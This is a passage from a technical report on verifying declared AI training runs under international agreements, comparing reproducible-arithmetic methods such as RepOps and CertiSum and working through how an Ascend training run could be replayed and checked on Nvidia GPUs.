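- A multiplication and an addition always round separately, because compilers merge them on some chips and not on others.
- Subnormal numbers always become zero, because Apple's GPUs discard them.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position, whichever chip generates it.

The rule for subnormals follows from the general principle that every chip has to behave like the least capable one. The data order doesn't depend on the number of chips, so one machine can repeat the whole cluster's work by processing each GPU's share in turn and adding the gradients in the order the cluster used.

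Fixing the order of a floating-point sum loses much of the matrix units' speed. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained most of the model in int8, a format that stores whole numbers in 8 bits. The matrix unit adds int8 products exactly in a 32-bit integer. Even 4,096 of the largest products add up to about 66 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion. The order of addition doesn't affect the result, so the chip can do these multiplications at full speed.

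Training was still much slower than usual. On one machine with eight H100s, ordinary BF16 training in PyTorch processed 6.8 times as many tokens per second as RepOps. On six machines the ratio was 5.2, mainly because PyTorch lost more time to communication. A version of RepOps that used BF16 was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. These figures exclude the time the developer spent hashing the model's state at every step. With hashing on, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Moving the hashing onto the GPUs should recover most of the speed lost to it.

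The low precision caused other problems. The gradients grew steadily in one early run and blew up in another, and both runs needed a change to the training method. By the end, the loss differed from that of a BF16 run on the same data by about 0.2, or about 8% of the final loss of 2.58. A developer who wanted the best possible model would see that as a drawback, in addition to the lost time.

Donaghy and colleagues published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can replay a step and compare hashes. At the reported speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, or 25 hours for 100 steps. Donaghy and colleagues report matching hashes when they restarted their own cluster from a checkpoint, but no replay on a different number of devices, as Rhyner and colleagues point out. RepOps is also proprietary, which a suspicious government might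 not accept.

To support Ascend, somebody would have to write an Ascend version of every RepOps operation. The int8 multiplications might be the easy part, if the Cube unit adds int8 products exactly as Nvidia's units do.

### Testing whether a sum is already exact

Rhyner and colleagues' method, CertiSum, also gives identical bits on different chips, but it lets each chip add in its own order whenever the order can't affect the result. It works for MXFP4, in which each block's scale is a power of two. Every number in a block is a whole multiple of half the scale, and its size is at most 6 times the scale.

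Take a row of one matrix and a column of the other, and write all their entries as whole numbers, a and b, each counted in that line's smallest half-scale. FP32 stores every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. So if

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then every partial sum fits, whichever products the chip adds first. No rounding takes place, and all chips that keep those 24 bits must return the same result. (CertiSum also checks that the numbers are neither too large nor too small for FP32's range.)

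If all blocks share one scale, a sum of 4,096 products always passes, because each product is at most 12 × 12 = 144 and the sum is at most 589,824. The sum can fail if the blocks have very different scales. For example, if some blocks in both the row and the column have a scale 32 times the smallest, their products can reach 147,456, and 114 products of that size add up to more than the limit.

Adding up all the absolute products would cost as much as the multiplication itself. While it converts the numbers to MXFP4, CertiSum therefore collects three figures for each row and column: the sum of the sizes L, the largest size M and the sum of squares Q. The total can't exceed the smallest of

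Lₐ · M_b, Mₐ · L_b and √(Qₐ · Q_b)

For a = (1, 2, 0, 4) and b = (3, 1, 12, 2), the absolute products add up to 13. The sum of absolute values, the largest absolute value and the sum of squares are 7, 4 and 21 for a, and 18, 12 and 158 for b, so the limits are 84, 72 and about 58. All three are far above 13, but one limit below 2²⁴ is enough to prove that the sum is exact. Given these figures, the check takes the same few operations however long the sum is.

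When the test fails, CertiSum tries two tighter limits that take more computation. If those fail too, it recalculates the sum exactly by splitting it into shorter pieces, adding in FP64 or using very wide integers. On web text, 99.2% of the matrix outputs in a 200-step run needed no more than 24 bits, but CertiSum could use the fast route for a smaller share of the work. In attention and most of the gradient calculation, the test fails so often that CertiSum goes straight to the exact kernels. These account for 46–68% of the arithmetic in matrix multiplications.

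For sums that span several chips, CertiSum assigns numbers to blocks by their position in the whole matrix, so dividing the matrix differently doesn't change the scales. The chips combine their partial sums without rounding and round once at the end.

In the 200-step comparison of AMD and Nvidia chips described earlier, CertiSum's losses, fingerprints at each step, and final weights and optimizer state all matched bit for bit. On the AMD chips, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps, and the run still matched a single-GPU run.

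They measured the slowdown only on AMD chips, with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on up to four GPUs. A CertiSum step took 11.8–60.5% longer than an ordinary MXFP4 step at the larger input sizes, and 15.4–77.3% longer at the smaller ones. CertiSum steps took 16–22% longer on code than on web text, because more sums needed exact treatment.

Much of the apparent gap between CertiSum and Open-1B comes from the baseline, because Open-1B's slowdown is relative to BF16. Compared with BF16, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long at the larger sizes and up to 1.36 times as long at some of the smaller ones. A developer now training in BF16 might therefore lose no time at the larger sizes, but would have to train in 4 bits and replace its matrix multiplications, attention kernels and sums across chips. All the remaining operations would also have to give identical results on both kinds of chip.

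CertiSum would require less investigation of Ascend chips than an emulator would. Mainly, someone would need to establish whether the Cube unit preserves every whole number below 2²⁴ while it adds. If the unit kept as few binary places as the H100's native FP8 unit, the test would certify inexact sums as exact. Rhyner and colleagues expect the method to extend to Nvidia's NVFP4 format with new limits and kernels, but they don't discuss Huawei's HiFloat4.

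### Faults and missing evidence

Exact comparison still produces false alarms. A hardware fault that changes one bit of the developer's record will cause a mismatch, even if a tolerance would have allowed the change. If an honest 90-day run has the 6 to 13 faults estimated earlier, a checker that replays 300 of its 700 segments can expect to find between three and six of them. The developer can reduce the number of false alarms by running suspicious steps twice before saving them, since two correct runs should now agree exactly.

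Arithmetic that gives the same results on any hardware also removes evidence about which hardware was used. Cankaya notes that if a developer uses kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, nobody can recover the batch size from the results. With CertiSum, the final weights don't show whether the developer used one GPU or four, or whose chips they were. A rule about the amount or type of hardware would need some other check. An emulator that matches only one chip and one set of kernels gives the checker more evidence about the hardware.

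The table compares these methods with checking by tolerance, which Yao and colleagues used for finished models. With every method in the table, a false declaration about a segment can also go undetected because the checker never replays that segment.

| Method | Chips shown | Slowdown | What the developer must change | Room left in a replayed segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (Yao and colleagues) | four Nvidia GPUs, running models only | little or none; the checker repeats the work at normal speed | save checkpoints, data order and settings | any change whose effect stays below the tolerance |
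| Emulation (Badash and colleagues; Cankaya) | matrix units of three Nvidia generations; one full forward pass, on an A100 | none for the developer; at least 10 times the computing for the checker, on much slower processors | record software versions, batch sizes and division of work; avoid random-order additions | only changes that leave every bit the same |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Nvidia A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti | 1.2–1.4 times as long to train, 1.3–1.7 times to check | calculate in FP64, round after each layer and store the rounding decisions | a choice of direction where the two chips round differently |
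| Fixed rules (Donaghy and colleagues) | trained on Nvidia H100s; library also supports Apple GPUs and CPUs | 5.2–6.8 times slower than BF16, before hashing | use int8 and replace every operation | only changes that leave every bit the same, including the type and number of chips |
| Exactness test (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | 11.8–60.5% over ordinary MXFP4 at larger input sizes | train in MXFP4; replace matrix, attention and cross-chip operations | only changes that leave every bit the same, including the type and number of chips |

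## How would a run on Ascend be checked on Nvidia GPUs, and what would the check show?

Until someone demonstrates an exact method on Ascend chips, a checker with Nvidia GPUs would have to accept differences within a tolerance. No published study appears to have tested a tolerance-based check on a segment of Ascend training. The closest is TrainBridge, by Chen and colleagues, which moved programs in the opposite direction, from H100s to Ascend chips. It compared loss, accuracy and speed, but did not load a checkpoint from one chip onto the other and compare weights.

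The procedure below is therefore an illustration. Its model, chip counts and tolerances are invented, and its timings assume that every chip reaches 35% of its peak speed.

### The run and its records

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 30 billion parameters in BF16 on 512 Ascend 910C chips. The developer splits each matrix across a group of eight chips, and each of the 64 groups processes its own share of the batch. The run has 70,000 steps of 16 million tokens each. Chen and colleagues put the 910C's peak BF16 speed at roughly 76% of the H100's, so a step takes about 21 seconds and the whole run about 17 days.

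The developer should commit to its plan before training starts. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, has each participant post a "blueprint" in advance that gives the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure. For a check across vendors, the plan also has to name the software. Chen and colleagues list PyTorch 2.7.1, CANN 8.5.0 and torch-npu 2.7.1.post2 for their Ascend runs. The developer would add which fused operators it uses, how it divides the matrices and the order in which HCCL adds results from different chips.

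The developer should not choose its own random numbers, because a developer who could arrange the data freely might find an order that leads to weights it had picked beforehand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes verifiably random starting weights and data order among the conditions that make a false record harder to construct.

A full checkpoint of this model, including Adam's averages, takes up 360 gigabytes. The checker wants segments of ten steps, because changing vendors probably makes the results drift apart faster, but saving a checkpoint every ten steps would take 2.5 petabytes. The developer could instead save one every 100 steps, which takes 252 terabytes, and publish a hash of the model's state every ten steps. When the checker picks a segment, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint before it, repeats up to 100 steps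 and hands over the states whose hashes match the published ones. This works only if the developer's training repeats bit for bit on its own chips.

### Porting the program and testing the port

Somebody then has to rewrite the CANN program for CUDA. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer port its own code to the checker's hardware. The developer knows best what its kernels do, but it may gain from an inaccurate port, so the checker needs its own tests.

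*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of moving research code to Google's chips, checks that the ported program runs and that it uses the new chip rather than silently falling back to the CPU. It also reports how closely the loss and other results agree, but sets no pass mark. It argues that no single numerical tolerance can reliably separate rounding differences from defects across workloads, and treats a large difference as a reason to investigate.

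A replay needs finer tests than a comparison of final losses. The checker could proceed in this order:

1. Run single operators on inputs recorded during the Ascend run, as Huawei's Accuracy Pre-Check does.
2. Run one whole layer forwards and backwards.
3. Compute the loss and gradient for one recorded batch.
4. Take one optimizer step from a recorded checkpoint, with Adam's averages loaded.

The checker must finish these tests before it calibrates. Otherwise, if the Ascend program holds its attention scores in FP32 and the port rounds them to BF16, calibration would count the resulting error as a hardware difference and widen the tolerance to cover it.

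The checker also has to decide whether PyTorch runs the GPU program one operation at a time or compiles it first, which fuses operations. In Chen and colleagues' tests on eight H100s, compiling cut one program's training time from 338 to 128 seconds. But the compiler may not fuse the same operations that were fused on the Ascend chips, so the rounding could differ. A checker who turns the compiler off to control the rounding could need about 2.6 times as long, unless they write fused kernels by hand.

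### Fitting the run onto fewer chips

The checker in this example has 64 H100s. It keeps the groups of eight, because dividing the matrices differently would change the sums. Each of its eight groups does the work of eight Ascend groups in turn. The checker stores the gradient from each share and adds the gradients in the order that HCCL used.

The H100s have less memory to spare. At 32 bits per number, the weights, gradients and Adam's averages take up 480 gigabytes, or 60 per chip. If a 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, the developer has 68 gigabytes left on each 910C for the intermediate values that the backward pass needs, and the checker has 20 on each H100.

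Discarding most intermediate values and recomputing them during the backward pass saves memory. This is safer than feeding the GPUs smaller batches, which might make Nvidia's library choose other kernels. The recomputed values are identical if the kernels are deterministic. The extra forward pass adds about a third to the work, so a ten-step segment takes about half an hour on the 64 GPUs. A sample of 300 segments takes six days, or about 16 days without the compiler.

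### Calibration decides whether the scheme works

Calibration shows whether the check can work, because it measures how far a faithful GPU replay ends up from an accurate Ascend record. The other steps are mostly engineering. If that distance is 1% of the distance the weights moved in ten steps, the checker can set a tolerance of 3% and still catch many false declarations. If it is 50%, a replay is nearly useless. Nobody seems to have measured this distance between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

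In the example, the checker waits until the developer has published all its hashes, then picks 50 segments at random from the whole run. It replays each one on its H100s and again on a group of eight Ascend chips. The Ascend replay should match the developer's record exactly, which confirms that the developer reported the segment honestly and named the right software. The checker uses the distance between the GPU replay and the record for calibration.

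Repeating the same segment would add little if the kernels are deterministic. Cankaya found no variation between ten repeats of the same inference task on any of seven Nvidia products. Replaying different segments would be more useful, especially segments from different phases of training.

*OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training done by someone else, calibrates before the provider starts. The calibrator trains honestly for a few short intervals, for example five, and replays each on several kinds of accelerator. After each replay, the accelerator computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones. Because the same chip computes both gradients, its rounding errors in this step largely cancel, and the remaining difference comes mainly from the drift in the weights.

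Calibrating in advance keeps the tolerance fixed, but a few early intervals can't cover the later phases of training. The two sides could instead agree on the procedure and the safety margin before the run, then take the measurements afterwards.

A calibration also goes out of date. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) checks training on a GPU against a recalculation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. It measures differences broadly, then on the actual pair of devices. A new GPU family requires recalibration. After a change in the GPU's software, the checker first tests whether the differences between honest runs still fit the old range. The same rule would suit CANN updates.

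Some systems take shortcuts that would not work between Ascend and Nvidia chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) chooses its threshold from the number format and an acceptable error, but two chips can both use BF16 and still round at different points. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), on hardware benchmarks, sets a new tolerance on each device. Its error floors on two other machines were 1.00 to 1.26 times those on the first, in tests that included Nvidia's TF32 format. The machines had similar hardware, so this narrow range doesn't suggest that an Ascend chip's error floors would fall inside it.

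### Who calibrates, and with whose chips

The checker needs trusted Ascend results to calibrate against, so it must either get some Ascend chips or accept the developer's figures. The table compares the options for the example run.

| Arrangement | Ascend chips the checker needs | Time on those chips | Comparison | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies the calibration | none | none | tolerance | the developer's figures |
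| Small calibration set | 8 | 8 days for 50 segments | tolerance | Ascend chips, during calibration |
| Matching facility | 64 | 6 days for 300 segments | identical bits | Ascend chips, for every replay |

Eight chips are enough in the example because they hold one full copy of the model and can process the 64 shares of the batch one after another. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that the checker copy only single pods (closely connected groups) of the developer's hardware.

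The eight Ascend chips used for calibration could replay all 300 segments in 47 days, and the checker would then not need a tolerance. Calibrating on 50 segments takes a sixth of that time, so the saving is large only if one calibration serves several runs. *OVIG* plans to reuse its calibration in later audits. Replaying on GPUs still has the advantage of using hardware from another supplier.

Calibrating for a run with 100 times as much computation per step would take eight chips about two years, even if the model fit on them. The checker would have to calibrate on fewer or shorter segments, so it would have a less reliable estimate of the largest difference an honest run could produce.

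A developer that supplies the calibration data can loosen the check by exaggerating the difference between the chips' results. Suppose the true difference is 1% of the weights' movement, but the developer produces its calibration segments with random-order kernels or an old version of CANN, which raises the measured difference to 5%. With a safety factor of 3, the tolerance becomes 15% instead of 3%. Under the simple update rule, the developer could then train with a learning rate 10% higher than it declared, and every replay would pass.

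The checker can prevent this by choosing the calibration segments after the developer has committed to its record, and by replaying them on its own Ascend chips. The developer would then have to use the noisy kernels throughout the real run, where the exact replay and the software list would reveal them. A deliberately inaccurate port has the same effect and is harder to notice, because the Ascend record is still accurate. The operator tests are the main protection against it.

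Baker and colleagues warn that hidden functions in the hardware could also compromise tests on the developer's type of chip. A chip could, for instance, round differently whenever it detected a calibration job. Buying the chips independently of the developer would help, though Huawei exports few. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding such chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers the checker trusts.

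### Choosing segments, comparing and settling a dispute

The checker picks most of its 300 segments at random and adds some in which the weights moved unusually far. Random sampling is poor at catching a developer who joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one, because only the joints are false and there may be very few of them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. One looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes, and another checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the developer says it was just trained on. Neither test repeats any training, and the checker can run every checkpoint on the same GPUs, so the difference between chips matters much less.

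For each chosen segment, the checker calculates r(k), the ratio of drift to movement, separately for each layer, because an error in one small layer can go unnoticed in a total over 30 billion weights.

Suppose one segment comes out at 6%, twice the tolerance. The checker first repeats the segment on other GPUs to rule out a fault in its own machines. It then replays it on the eight Ascend chips, which takes about four hours. If they reproduce the record exactly, the developer probably reported the segment honestly, and the port or the tolerance needs correcting. If they don't, the developer either misreported the segment or had a hardware fault, and the two sides can search for the first operation that went wrong. A checker without Ascend chips would have to start with that search and would have no neutral way to settle a close case.

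Some cases will stay unclear. For these, Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. The checker could first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, for example by sampling at a higher rate. It could then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows and, in extreme cases, demand that the developer temporarily halt some of its computing.

### Which claims the check could support

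A treaty is more likely to limit the size of a run or forbid certain data than to limit rounding errors. The table sorts five claims by how much tolerance each allows, from most to least.

| Claim | Tolerance it can bear | Does the evidence support a check across vendors? |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | almost any | yes, the checkpoint shows it directly |
| Amount of compute | large | yes for the number of operations, no for the time the chips were busy |
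| Number of steps | less than about 10% of the movement in a ten-step segment | plausible, but untested on Ascend and Nvidia |
| Data used | small | only for large changes |
| No undeclared training | a tighter tolerance would not help | no |

The checker can count the parameters in a checkpoint without a replay. A passed replay adds evidence that the developer trained those parameters. Secretly training a bigger model elsewhere would count as undeclared training.

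The amount of compute follows from the size of the model and the number of tokens. In the example, 30 billion parameters, 1.12 trillion tokens and six operations per parameter per token give about 2 × 10²³ operations. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁵, an error of several hundred per cent would still leave the run under the limit.

The operation count is a much weaker measure of how long the chips were busy. Some verification schemes add up the chip time behind all declared work to show that too little remains for a secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that chips often recompute values to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could use such a gap to hide other work.

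The gap between a slow and a fast Ascend program can be even larger. Chen and colleagues ported one program to eight 910C chips, where it took 563 seconds at first and 257 after tuning. A developer who ran the tuned version but declared the slow version's time would have 54% of the declared chip time left over. Replaying the run on Nvidia GPUs can't reveal this, because the GPU program's speed doesn't show how fast the Ascend version could be. Tuning the program on the small calibration set could reveal it.

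The error from a wrong step count depends on the directions of the updates. If all ten updates in a segment pointed the same way, leaving one out would put the weights off by about 10% of their net movement over the segment. If the updates were unrelated, the error would be about 32%, because the net movement then grows with the square root of the number of steps. A tolerance of 3% would catch either error.

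Claims about data are harder to check. A replay should reveal training on a completely different dataset, because the gradient would differ at every step. Smaller changes are harder to judge, because nobody has measured what share of the batch a developer could replace before a GPU replay of an Ascend run would reveal it. The memorisation test gives some independent evidence, but Baker and colleagues note that such methods have had only limited testing. They also note that random data order is incompatible with reinforcement learning that generates its data during training.

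Replay gives no evidence about training that the developer did not declare. To detect that training, the checker would have to know where the chips are and what they were doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require fewer chips.

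Some rules don't have this problem. According to Baker and colleagues, if a rule requires a developer to do certain work, it is enough to check that the declared work is genuine, which replay does. A treaty might, for example, require a certain amount of safety training. A cap on the number of chips a country owns needs no replay.

### What the treaty proposals say about replay

Scher and Thiergart want data centre operators to keep detailed records of their training runs, so that a checker can re-run parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. They think operators could start keeping these records within a year. They rate re-running as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development, and think the trusted data centre could take up to six years. Their main worry is security, and they say the data centre might need new AI chips.

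Baker and colleagues deal more directly with differing chips in a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They write that a checker can either eliminate the variation or model it statistically, provided it doesn't hide the signs of cheating. They cite training experiments in which random hardware variation was small compared with those signs. But they treat differences between chip designs as a separate source of variation, and the experiments don't establish how large it would be between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

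Their paper also gives three ways to avoid relying entirely on the developer's type of chip. The developer can convert its code for the checker's hardware, as in the example above. The checker can model the chip's expected behaviour from physical measurements, or emulate the chip. One expert they interviewed estimated that emulation takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original run and considered it practical only at very small scales.

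The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues relies more on new equipment. Under its scheme, states would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre for confidential computations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared workloads. The Oxford report includes the first but not the second, while the proposals by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues include both.

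Koopmanschap and Barten treat replay as one safeguard alongside inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If doubts remain, they propose switching the chips off. A weak tolerance therefore matters less in their scheme than it would if replay were the only check.

### The objection about the whole software stack

Harack and colleagues title one appendix "Reliable digital verification typically requires looking at the whole stack". For replay, this means a matching result is only as trustworthy as the code, compiler, drivers, firmware and chips that produced it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand and hidden in the data. A checker who ran that program unchanged on matching Ascend chips would reproduce the record exactly without detecting the substitution.

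Replaying on another vendor's chips answers part of the objection. The checker has to rebuild the program from source code it can read, and a hidden function in CANN or in the Ascend chip won't carry over to a GPU. Baker and colleagues argue that this forces any hidden behaviour to stay close to normal behaviour. But if the check tolerates small differences, the developer has as much room for hidden behaviour as for any other small change.

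The program's structure can limit that room further. Baker and colleagues propose that the checker accept only code with separate functions for the forward pass and loss, the backward pass and the weight update. The checker passes data between these functions itself and prevents them from exchanging anything else. It can also replace the backward pass with a version known to be correct. The checker can then focus most of the remaining inspection on the forward pass, where a developer would have the most freedom to hide something.

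Secrecy is also a difficulty because the checker needs the developer's code, weights and data. Scher and Thiergart consider this a major drawback, since some governments may guard such information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the trusted cluster, so that the checker supplies and secures the chips while the developer supervises their use and limits what information leaves the building. A Chinese developer would still have to load its model onto American GPUs running Nvidia's drivers and trust that physical isolation would prevent leaks.
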